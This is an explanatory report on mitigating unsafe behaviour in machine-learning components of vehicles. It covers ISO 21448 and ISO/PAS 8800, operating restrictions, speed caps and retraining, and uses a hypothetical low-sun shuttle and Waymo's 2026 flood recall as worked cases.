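# Mitigating unsafe behaviour found in machine-learning components of safety-critical vehicles

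## What can be done once a vehicle's learned component is found to behave unsafely?

Cars, and some trains and aircraft, contain machine-learning (ML) components, which are parts of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers. The usual example is a pedestrian detector. To build one, engineers collect street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, then run a training procedure that adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its output matches the markings. Some ML components help a human driver, as in automatic emergency braking. Others work inside an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a road vehicle without continuous human control. A driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, for example, has an ADS.

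Every learned component makes errors, and mitigation is needed when someone establishes that one kind of error endangers people. For example, a detector may overlook pedestrians when the sun is low, or a braking system may react to a road sign as though it were a stationary car. The developer or operator can then restrict where and when the vehicle drives, retrain or otherwise repair the model, add a monitor that checks it, or contain its errors by giving the vehicle something safer to do. Each of these is a mitigation, a measure that lowers the risk from a known unsafe behaviour. If a camera performs badly in rain, one mitigation is to switch off the car's automated mode in heavy rain. The car may still be caught in a sudden cloudburst with the mode on, and that danger is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation.

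The central document for road vehicles is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), which describes how to deal with systems that can be dangerous even when nothing in them has broken. It provides most of the field's vocabulary and a procedure for addressing a problem once it is found.

### From a wrong output to a hazard

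An ML component rarely controls a vehicle directly. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes how an automated vehicle uses a road-sign detector. The system first evens out the light in each camera image and removes sensor noise, and it can reject the image if it is too dark or the camera has dead pixels. The detector then places a box around each object, and a classifier gives each box a label, such as "stop sign". These results go into a database of tracked objects, together with data from other channels. The software that selects the vehicle's next action uses this database, not the image.

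Missing a stop sign in one frame changes very little, because the camera captures the sign in many frames as the vehicle approaches. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and converts it into a permissible probability of missing any single sign. He then considers how many detections the decision software needs and how far ahead the vehicle must begin to brake. The resulting requirement is that the detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second gives the detector almost sixty attempts, and three scattered misses do no harm.

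A detector can meet the 95% requirement on average over frames and still fail nearly every time in one kind of encounter. It meets the requirement if it misses one frame in twenty at every sign, but also if it detects nineteen signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth, in which case the vehicle drives straight through a junction. Errors with a common cause tend to cluster like this, because glare that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next.

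False detections need similar care. When there is no stop sign, Hawkins requires the detector to report none with a probability above 99% per frame. At ten frames a second, an error rate close to 1% would still produce a false detection about every ten seconds, so later stages have to wait for confirmation before braking.

An error becomes a safety problem through its effect on the vehicle. A hazard is a vehicle-level condition that can lead to harm, such as not braking for a person in the path. A missing bounding box in one image is not a hazard. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance that causes a hazard although nothing is broken. In one of ISO's examples, an adaptive cruise control drives too close to the car in front because its following distance is incompletely specified. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns a functional insufficiency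 into hazardous behaviour. In another ISO example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road led to the mistake.

These terms describe a chain of events, and a mitigation can act at any link. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element of the system, and that element gives a wrong output. This output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if somebody is in a position to get hurt and nobody gains control in time. If the camera is the only source of information about pedestrians, its insufficiency leads directly to the hazard, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If a radar would also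 have to fail, the camera's insufficiency is a multiple-point one. In ISO's example of a highway assistant that requires the driver to watch the road, an accident happens only if one condition leads the system onto a wrong trajectory, the driver is inattentive, and a second condition prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention.

None of this involves a fault in the ordinary sense, so replacing the camera with an identical one would not stop the misses. Faults fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 opposes treating functional insufficiencies as equivalent to faults because they need different measures. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but it assigns them their own measures because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

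### How unsafe behaviour comes to light

Engineers can identify some unsafe behaviour before the vehicle moves through a hazard analysis, in which they go through what the vehicle is supposed to do and ask how each function could endanger someone. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), ISO 21448 allows analysts to set aside a hazardous behaviour if every hazard that could follow from it is either controllable in general or harmless. They cannot set aside unintended braking by an emergency braking system, because the driver behind may not be able to stop and the resulting collision can injure people.

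The analysis also has to cover conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. A shuttle's ODD might be campus roads in daylight at up to 25 km/h. People do not always respect such limits. In one of ISO's examples, a driver activates a highway function in a town, and the vehicle fails to react to a stop sign.

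Testing finds problems that nobody anticipated, or measures ones they suspected. In Hawkins's example, the verification team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images to simulate fog. The detector had to keep a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed objects, false detections and the position of the boxes. The selected model met this requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. This kind of result identifies the range of conditions in which the component does not meet its requirement, which is more useful for choosing a mitigation than a single score for all weather conditions.

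Simulation extends the search to situations that are rare or dangerous on the road. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that encodes a layout, such as a narrow passage or an object hidden behind clutter, as a text file and runs it in the game engine Unity-3D. If the vehicle's navigation software violates a safety boundary, the method flags the layout as an unknown, unsafe scenario and logs it with the measurements.

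The phrase "unknown, unsafe" comes from the way ISO 21448 classifies scenarios. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from unknown to known, but does not make anyone safer until it is mitigated. If the scenario was found in simulation rather than on the road, it is also unclear whether the real sensor would have failed in the same way.

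Finally, unsafe behaviour can be found during operation, through collisions, near misses, interventions by a safety driver, or complaints from the public. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to the 2022 edition, covering what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve an issue. In the United States, an incident or complaint may lead to a recall, the formal process by which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect. The remedy can be a software update. For example, a carmaker that learns its automated cars do not slow down for school buses can file a recall and update the software in every car remotely.

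### Matching the option to the cause

A restriction narrows the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. Retraining changes the model, usually by adding examples of the situation that it handles badly. Retraining can also cause a regression, in which the new version mishandles a case that an earlier version handled correctly. For example, a retrained detector might detect pedestrians against the sun but miss cyclists at dusk whom the old version detected.

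The remaining options leave the model unchanged. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the vehicle can trust an ML component's input or output. Simple examples are a test for glare in the camera image and the image-rejection step in Hawkins's sign detector. Rejecting an image helps only if the vehicle has a sensible fallback, which is what it does when the normal function is rejected or unavailable. For example, it might slow to walking pace and rely on radar. If the vehicle cannot continue its trip, the fallback should lead to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, often a safe stop, such as a shuttle standing at the kerb with its hazard lights on. At Level 3 of the automation scale that ISO uses, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system must carry out the fallback itself.

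The appropriate option depends on why the component failed. ISO distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance. For ML-based systems, Patel and colleagues add more specific weaknesses: biased or incomplete training data, poor generalisation to new events, and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs. Distinguishing five causes helps in choosing a mitigation.

| Cause | Driving example | Option it points to |
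|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong requirement | The specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it | Correct the specification, then retrain and retest against it; restrict operation until then |
| Gap in the data | The training images contain very little heavy rain | Collect or synthesise the missing examples and retrain; restrict operation in rain, or monitor for it, in the meantime |
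| Model error | The training images cover low sun well and the detector still misses people in it | Change the model or the training method; if the error persists, add a different sensor, or a monitor with a fallback |
| Bad interaction with planning | The label on one person flips between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and the planner discards its track at each flip | Change the planning rule or the interface between the two parts |
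| Changed environment | A city fills with a kind of electric scooter that did not exist when the developer gathered its data | Monitor for unfamiliar objects and restrict the affected routes, then update the data and retrain |

Diagnosis is less tidy than the table suggests. If a detector appears to miss a pedestrian against a low sun, engineers can first replay the recording and look at the raw image. If the sun has whitened out the part of the image where the person stood, the model never received the information, and retraining on images from that camera will not recover it, though a different sensor might. If the person is plainly visible, the engineers should next check the detector's output. A correct box around the person suggests that the fault is in the tracking or planning software. It makes sense to examine the training data only if the image is good and the box is missing, and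 the engineers should then count how many comparable images the model had to learn from. They may also discover that nobody wrote down a requirement for low sun. In that case the test set probably lacks such images too, and a retrained model would pass the old tests whether or not the problem had been fixed.

Data gaps can be quite mundane. In Hawkins's example, the vehicle was to drive in Britain, but the images, about 52,000 in 43 classes of sign, came from German roads. The developers had to remove signs that do not occur in Britain. They also found too few samples with heavy rain, so they added synthetic images and inspected a random sample of these for relevance and accuracy. Any such repair relies on an assumption, in this case that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

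A fix can leave the learned component unchanged. Patel and colleagues summarise work by Cao and others on vehicles that lose track of their own position in fog. The proposed modification detects poor visibility and adapts the filter that combines the position measurements. Like many practical mitigations, it is part monitor and part repair.

### The loop in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, as summarised by Betschinske and colleagues, arranges this work as a loop. The developer specifies and designs the function (clause 5), identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk (clause 6), then searches systematically for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions (clause 7). If the developer judges that the function cannot be safe enough as it stands, clause 8 requires a modification. Its headings list system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority,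 and measures against foreseeable misuse. The developer then updates the specification and design with the modification and repeats the process from there.

That restart is the part most relevant to mitigation, because a mitigation can introduce new hazards. If a developer adds a glare monitor, the vehicle now brakes in situations where it previously drove on. Sudden braking is itself a hazard, so the developer needs to revisit the hazard analysis. The same is true of a restriction. For example, a shuttle that may not run in low sun needs a rule for what to do when the sun breaks through clouds halfway along its route.

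Once the developer considers the function acceptable without further modification, it defines a verification and validation strategy (clause 9), evaluates the known hazardous scenarios (clause 10), and gathers evidence about the unknown ones, for instance through long-term fleet testing (clause 11). The developer must then argue that the function is safe, as the basis for a recommendation to release it (clause 12). After release, the developer must monitor the function in the field and check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release still holds (clause 13). If it does not, the developer searches for insufficiencies again.

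The loop needs a condition for stopping, and the acceptance criterion provides it. Betschinske and colleagues work through the example of automatic emergency braking in an annex to the standard. Unintended braking by the system must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers:

P(unintended braking by the system) ≤ P(rear-end collision caused by humans)

Dividing the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the annual number of rear-end collisions, A, gives the average distance between collisions, B = M/A. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres, and a vehicle with the braking system would have to travel at least that far, on average, between unintended interventions. The annex uses the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A to make B as large as possible and the criterion stricter. The comparison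 is still rough. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is conservative in treating every unintended braking event as if it led to a collision, but it does not account for the rear-end collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent.

A criterion of this kind applies to the whole vehicle, but retraining changes one component. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle-level criterion down into performance that a developer can verify for each component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises it as vague about how to do this. Hawkins offers one possible method, converting missed signs per 1,000 miles into a percentage of frames, but the conversion depends on assumptions about speed, braking and the decision software. If any of those changes, the detector's target must change too. Reporting that a new detector is "ten times better" therefore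 doesn't show how much safer the vehicle is.

The argument that clause 12 calls for is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The shuttle's safety case might include the claim that low sun no longer endangers pedestrians because the vehicle does not run within an hour of sunrise or sunset. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. One defeater here is that in December the sun is low even at noon, when the shuttle could still be running.

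### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 21448 names machine learning as a source of hazardous behaviour but is not specifically about it. ISO's more specialised document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) covering safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Experts from 17 countries worked on it, according to the safety-certification company UL (2025).

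ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and builds on ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, because ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings.

Three of the additions matter most to someone who has just found an unsafe behaviour. The first is a causal model of how errors arise in AI systems, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The second is a dataset lifecycle, in which gaps in the data are safety issues that need analysis and countermeasures. The third is a set of activities for the time after release. ISO also gives guidance on the assurance argument for the AI elements, but leaves hazard and risk analysis to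 the vehicle-level standards.

The team that builds a detector cannot decide alone whether the detector's weakness is acceptable, because the team does not know how the rest of the vehicle will respond to the error. Hawkins lists two situations that the team must report to the developers of the surrounding system: when the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, and when it meets them for only part of its input space. The haze result is an example of the second. The detector team can state where performance drops, but the people responsible for the vehicle decide whether it should then slow down, stop, or stay in the depot.

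The ISO document offers principles for building an argument for each project. Its introduction explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. A developer who follows the document must therefore still show that a particular fix works.

The specification is already due for replacement. ISO still lists the 2024 edition as published, but with the status "to be revised". The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for the same document dates that status to 10 February 2026. The catalogue also shows two preliminary projects for a revised specification as abandoned, but new entries for two parts of a full International Standard appeared on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements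 and the AI safety lifecycle. Both are newly registered projects, so the 2024 text remains the one to work from. The German standards institute, DIN, also lists a planned companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, begun in June 2026.

The parent standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is also being revised. Its second edition reached the stage of a working-draft study on 3 July 2026. Clause numbers and some definitions may change before the loop described above does.

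### Interim and final measures

A developer usually has to act before finding the cause. An interim measure reduces the danger while the investigation continues. A final measure supports the developer's claim, made after evaluating the changed vehicle, that the residual risk is acceptable. The contents of ISO/PAS 8800 show a similar distinction. Within the evaluation of field risk, countermeasures come under one heading, and retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment come under another.

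Restricting a vehicle's operation is a natural interim measure because the operator can often do it the same day. Suppose a shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian at eight in the morning, with the sun just above the road. The operator can cancel the early services by the next day, whereas collecting images, retraining the detector and evaluating the result might take months. Handing control to a human is another quick measure if a trained person is on board.

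An operator who acts before knowing the cause has to guess which conditions trigger the unsafe behaviour, and the guess may be too narrow. If reflections from a wet road were responsible as well as direct sunlight, cancelling the early services would not prevent the behaviour on rainy evenings. A shuttle that stays in the depot whenever the sun is low also collects no recordings of pedestrians in low sun, which the developer needs for retraining. Supervised test drives or tests on a closed track can provide these recordings.

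Whether a measure is interim or final depends on its purpose, not its type. A restriction can be final if the operator is willing to keep it permanently, and a hurried software update can be interim. A problem arises when an interim measure becomes permanent only because no further accident has happened, without anyone evaluating it as a permanent measure.

### A shuttle in low sun

The options can be compared using a hypothetical driverless shuttle that meets 1,000,000 pedestrians a year, 50,000 of them in low sun. A "miss" is a dangerous encounter in which the detector never detects the pedestrian during the approach, so without another safeguard the shuttle does not brake in time. Not every miss causes an injury, since some pedestrians will step aside.

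The detector has 1,000,000 pedestrian encounters a year, 5% of them in low sun. It misses 1 pedestrian in 200 in low sun, or 250 a year, and 1 in 100,000 in all other conditions, or 9.5 a year. Low sun therefore accounts for about 96% of the 259.5 misses, which can't be seen from the overall rate of roughly 1 miss in 3,850 encounters.

The developer considers three mitigations. It could keep the shuttle off the road at the times when 90% of its low-sun encounters would occur. It could retrain the detector until it misses only 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in low sun. Or it could add a runtime monitor that catches 90% of the low-sun misses early enough for the shuttle to stop.

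| Measure | Low-sun encounters | Detector's misses in low sun | Caught by the monitor | Dangerous misses left in low sun | Other misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 9.5 | 259.5 |
| Exclude 90% of low-sun encounters | 5,000 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| Retrain to 1 miss in 2,000 | 50,000 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| Monitor that catches 90% in time | 50,000 | 250 | 225 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |

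All three leave 34.5 misses a year, a reduction of about 87%. The reason is visible if one writes the total as a formula:

total misses = E × p × (1 − c) + 9.5

Here E is the number of low-sun encounters, p is the detector's miss rate in low sun, and c is the share of those misses that the monitor catches in time. The restriction divides E by ten, retraining divides p by ten, and the monitor reduces (1 − c) from 1 to 0.1, so all three have the same arithmetical effect. No measure aimed at low sun can bring the total below 9.5.

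The three options differ considerably on the road. The restriction requires the operator to know in advance when and where the sun will be low enough to matter, and passengers lose the service that would have included 45,000 encounters. If those journeys move to other hours, the encounters will occur at the ordinary miss rate and add a negligible 0.45 expected misses. If low sun turns out to be the wrong description of the triggering condition, the 90% figure is also wrong.

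Retraining keeps the full service, but the calculation assumes that the detector still misses only 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in the other 950,000 encounters, which isn't guaranteed with a new model. The monitor avoids this problem because it leaves the detector unchanged, but it must flag misses while the shuttle still has room to stop. If it flags the same 225 misses too late, the total stays at 259.5.

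## When is it enough to restrict where, when and how fast the vehicle drives?

In the shuttle example, cancelling most services in low sun reduced the dangerous misses in that condition from 250 a year to 25, with no change to the detector. Most restrictions work this way, by reducing exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets the triggering condition. A speed cap mainly reduces severity, because a slower vehicle needs less room to stop and hits less hard if it cannot stop in time.

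A restriction that reduces exposure does not change how the vehicle behaves in the encounters that remain. If the shuttle's detector had missed half the pedestrians in low sun, it would still have missed 2,500 in the 5,000 remaining encounters. A restriction can therefore be enough by itself if it prevents nearly every encounter, or if the vehicle handles almost all of the rest safely.

### Kinds of restriction

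The simplest restriction is a map exclusion. The operator marks a road, junction or district as closed in its vehicles' maps, and the route planner avoids it. This suits a danger that stays in one place, such as an underpass that floods easily. Rules based on weather or time suit dangers that come and go. An operator might keep its vehicles off fast roads whenever a rain gauge reads above a set threshold. Such a rule needs a source of information and a threshold, and either can be wrong.

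Suspending service on a route or in a whole city is cruder, but it is useful when nobody yet knows the triggering condition, because it prevents encounters there with any such condition, including ones the engineers have not thought of. An operator can also withdraw part of its fleet. Halving the fleet roughly halves the encounters, but each remaining vehicle runs the same risk as before.

Authorities can also impose restrictions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to its summary of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to autonomous vehicles during an incident, such as a large fire. They send the manufacturer an electronic message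 that marks the zone, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. No other autonomous vehicles may enter. The two-minute limit applies only to the instruction, so a blocked vehicle may take much longer to get out. A manufacturer whose vehicles break the rule risks having its permit restricted or suspended. The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months.

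### What a speed cap buys

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time between the appearance of the danger and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. Take a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels 13.9 metres before it brakes and 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 30 metres. At 30 km/h it needs 8.3 metres plus 5.8 metres, or about 14 metres. Reducing the speed by 40% more than halves the stopping distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

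| Speed | Stopping distance, dry (6 m/s²) | Stopping distance, slippery (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 20 m |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 46 m |
| 64 km/h (40 mph) | 45 m | 71 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead on a dry road. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops with almost 6 metres to spare. A car travelling at 50 km/h is only 6 metres away when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

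Engineers can also turn the calculation round and derive the cap from the detector's range. If tests in fog show that the detector reliably detects pedestrians only within 20 metres, the highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

This gives about 38 km/h on the dry road and 30 km/h on the slippery one. A lower speed also gives the detector more images in which to detect an object. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover the last 80 metres at 30 km/h, compared with under six seconds at 50 km/h. The extra images do not help if glare lasts throughout the approach.

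If the detector never detects the pedestrian, the car does not brake, so the shorter stopping distance under a speed cap does not help. The cap still reduces the energy of the impact, which at 30 km/h is 36% of its value at 50 km/h. It has no such benefit against some dangers, such as water deep enough to carry the car away however slowly it enters.

### What a restriction depends on

The operator first needs to identify the right triggering condition. The shuttle's restriction was effective because most of the misses happened in low sun. If the same number of misses had been spread evenly over all encounters, cancelling the same services would have prevented about 12 misses a year instead of 225.

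The operator also has to know about the condition before the vehicle reaches it. The sun's height is known years ahead. Forecasters can usually predict heavy rain hours ahead, but often not which street the water will collect in, and nobody can forecast a burst water main. Without a forecast, the vehicle has to detect the condition itself, using a runtime monitor, from further away than its stopping distance. At 40 mph on a slippery road, it has to recognise deep water from more than 70 metres away.

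Some vehicles will already be on the road when the condition arises. If an operator responds to a storm by refusing new bookings, and a typical trip takes 20 minutes, some cars will still be driving 20 minutes later, so the operator has to decide at least that long before the streets flood. Calling vehicles back sooner requires somewhere safe for them to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company told its fleet to pull over and park during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. In a flooding street, a car may not have a dry kerb to stop at.

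A restriction also has to be enforced. A company that owns its fleet can block a road in the maps and stop dispatching cars. In privately owned cars, a restriction is harder to enforce if it relies on the driver, as in ISO's example of a highway function used in a town. The manufacturer can use software to prevent the function from starting there, but only if the car can determine its location.

### Human descriptions of a network's limits

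Engineers write an ODD in terms that people use, such as "daylight, dry roads, up to 50 km/h". Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that such terms may not describe the conditions in which a neural network performs well. The limits of many physical components are easy to measure. For example, a simple sensor can show when a part has left its working temperature range. But a neural network receives an image as an array of numbers, and two images that a person would both call "a clear day in a city street" can be very different arrays. The network may handle one correctly and the other badly. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus, and no practical ODD would exclude painted walls.

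The mismatch matters because developers use the ODD to choose training data and tests as well as to decide where the vehicle may go. Fog and rain make driving harder for people but do not necessarily cause a particular network to fail. If the network's weaknesses do not match the ODD's categories, a developer can restrict every category and still remove only a few of the errors. Ryan and McDermid warn that this can create false confidence.

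Ryan and McDermid propose that developers examine the trained network to find out where it performs well, then use the result to choose mitigations and build better detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Developers would retrain the network only if a gap in its performance is dangerous enough and no other measure deals with it more effectively. This would require translating the network's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible that is. Retraining may also change the network's limits, so a restriction that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

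A restriction only has to enclose the conditions in which the network fails, so it need not follow the network's limits exactly. A developer can add a margin, though this reduces service somewhat. Tests with artificial haze, like Hawkins's, can also show whether a human category is useful. A visibility limit makes sense if errors rise steeply with haze, but not if they are scattered across all levels. Human categories are also practical, because dispatchers, map editors and fire chiefs can only act on conditions that they can recognise.

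These replies hold for weaknesses that appear under a condition people can name, such as low sun. They do not help with the painted bus, because an operator cannot keep a vehicle away from every mural that the detector might mislabel. That kind of weakness needs a repair, a monitor or a second sensor.

### The Waymo flood recall

Waymo's 2026 recall shows what happens when a restriction is the only remedy in force. The company started service in San Antonio in February. In early April, one of its empty cars became stranded in floodwater, about two weeks before a more serious incident, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On 20 April, 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at the city's airport, and another empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit.

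Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then swept the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its vehicles' maps to stop them from operating at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation ADS. Waymo had already applied the restriction to all of them on 20 April. Because it owned every vehicle, it did not have to wait for other owners to act.

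In the filing, Waymo said that on higher-speed roads the vehicle may slow but not stop after detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane. The restriction made such encounters less likely without changing what the vehicle would do in one. Waymo left the cause field blank, so it is unclear from the filing whether the fault lay in a learned component. The car had detected the water, which suggests a problem in the software that chose its response. Developers can write that software by hand, train it from data or combine the two. The case is therefore useful evidence about restrictions, but it does not establish anything about ML components in particular. It also isn't a clear example of the mismatch that Ryan and McDermid describe, because the car did recognise what people would call a flooded road.

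The restriction failed a month later in Atlanta because information about the flooding came too late. On the afternoon of 20 May, heavy rain and blocked drains flooded streets across the city, and an empty Waymo car got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

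In San Antonio, by contrast, two flash flood warnings were in effect around the city on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, which does not say whether they came before the car reached the water. A rule that responds to official warnings might have kept that car off the road, but it could not have helped the one in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a broken water main (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

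Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was riding in another Waymo car during the storm when it got stuck three times. It first entered a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then stopped in water under a bridge, where the next lane was shallower. Her account suggests that the recall may have described the problem too narrowly, because the first incident happened in a car park rather than on a higher-speed road, and in the second the car did not slow down for the water. The first incident also shows how hard it can be to leave the ODD safely, because the car drove into water while trying to get out of the storm.

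Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and then paused it in Texas ahead of forecast storms, the Associated Press reported in *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Five cities were without service, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week. In San Antonio, Waymo had resumed driving without passengers by mid-May but did not carry passengers until September. By then it had adjusted its alerts to react faster to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

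It is unclear whether those updates are the final remedy for the recall. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not described the remedy, and it required an amended report. No amended report had surfaced by late November 2026, although Waymo may have filed one.

When San Francisco flooded on 18 November, Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least five cars still got stuck, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved her car to the right-hand lane. Other cars blocked traffic at flooded intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., when the streets were already under water. In Atlanta the flooding had come before the warnings, but in San Francisco the company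 had time to act and chose a restriction that was too weak. It paused its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, explaining that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

### Lost service and displaced risk

Suspending service early across a whole city avoids most of these problems, but it also cancels many trips that would have been safe. San Antonio's riders had no service for almost five months. Waymo had only a few dozen cars there, so the long pause disrupted relatively little of its service. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the company provides more than half a million trips a week across the country. It could hardly suspend all of them whenever rain is possible somewhere.

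People who cannot take a robotaxi may travel another way, as Knudsen did when she finished her journey with a human driver in the same storm. Whether a suspension reduces the total risk therefore depends on how robotaxis and human drivers compare in the conditions it covers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's own data from 170 million miles show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all the company's driving and does not show how the two compare on flooded streets. It does suggest that a suspension lasting well beyond the storm could increase the danger to pedestrians if riders switch to ordinary cars. The effect is smaller when people cancel their trips instead, as San Francisco's mayor urged them to do before the November storms.

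A map exclusion can also move risk to other roads while the service continues. If the vehicle avoids a fast road that may flood, it may drive through smaller streets with more pedestrians and junctions. If the detour is twice as long as the excluded stretch, the exclusion reduces the number of dangerous events only when the vehicle has fewer than half as many per kilometre on the detour. Waymo's recall filing identifies the risk the company meant to reduce but contains no estimate comparing the two routes, so it doesn't establish whether the total risk fell.

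## Can retraining remove the unsafe behaviour without adding a new one?

Unlike a restriction, retraining could let the shuttle run safely in low sun, provided the new detector handles all other conditions as well as the old one does. It may do worse in those conditions, because retraining changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the detector uses the same weights for every image.

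### From one failure to a training set

The developer first has to reproduce the failure in the old version, since otherwise nobody can show that a new version fixes it. For a detector, running the recorded images through the network again may be enough. Reproducing failures in driving decisions usually requires a simulator, because the vehicle's actions affect every later image. *RefineDrive* (2026) describes a method in which a simulator carries out each path that a driving model plans, and the developers collect the cases in which the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

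*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns autonomous heavy vehicles, proposes diagnosing a failure from the incident recording alone. This is quicker than rebuilding the scene, but someone still has to confirm the suspected cause. The paper cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several components even when the fix affected only one file. This is a reason to check that the model is at fault before retraining it.

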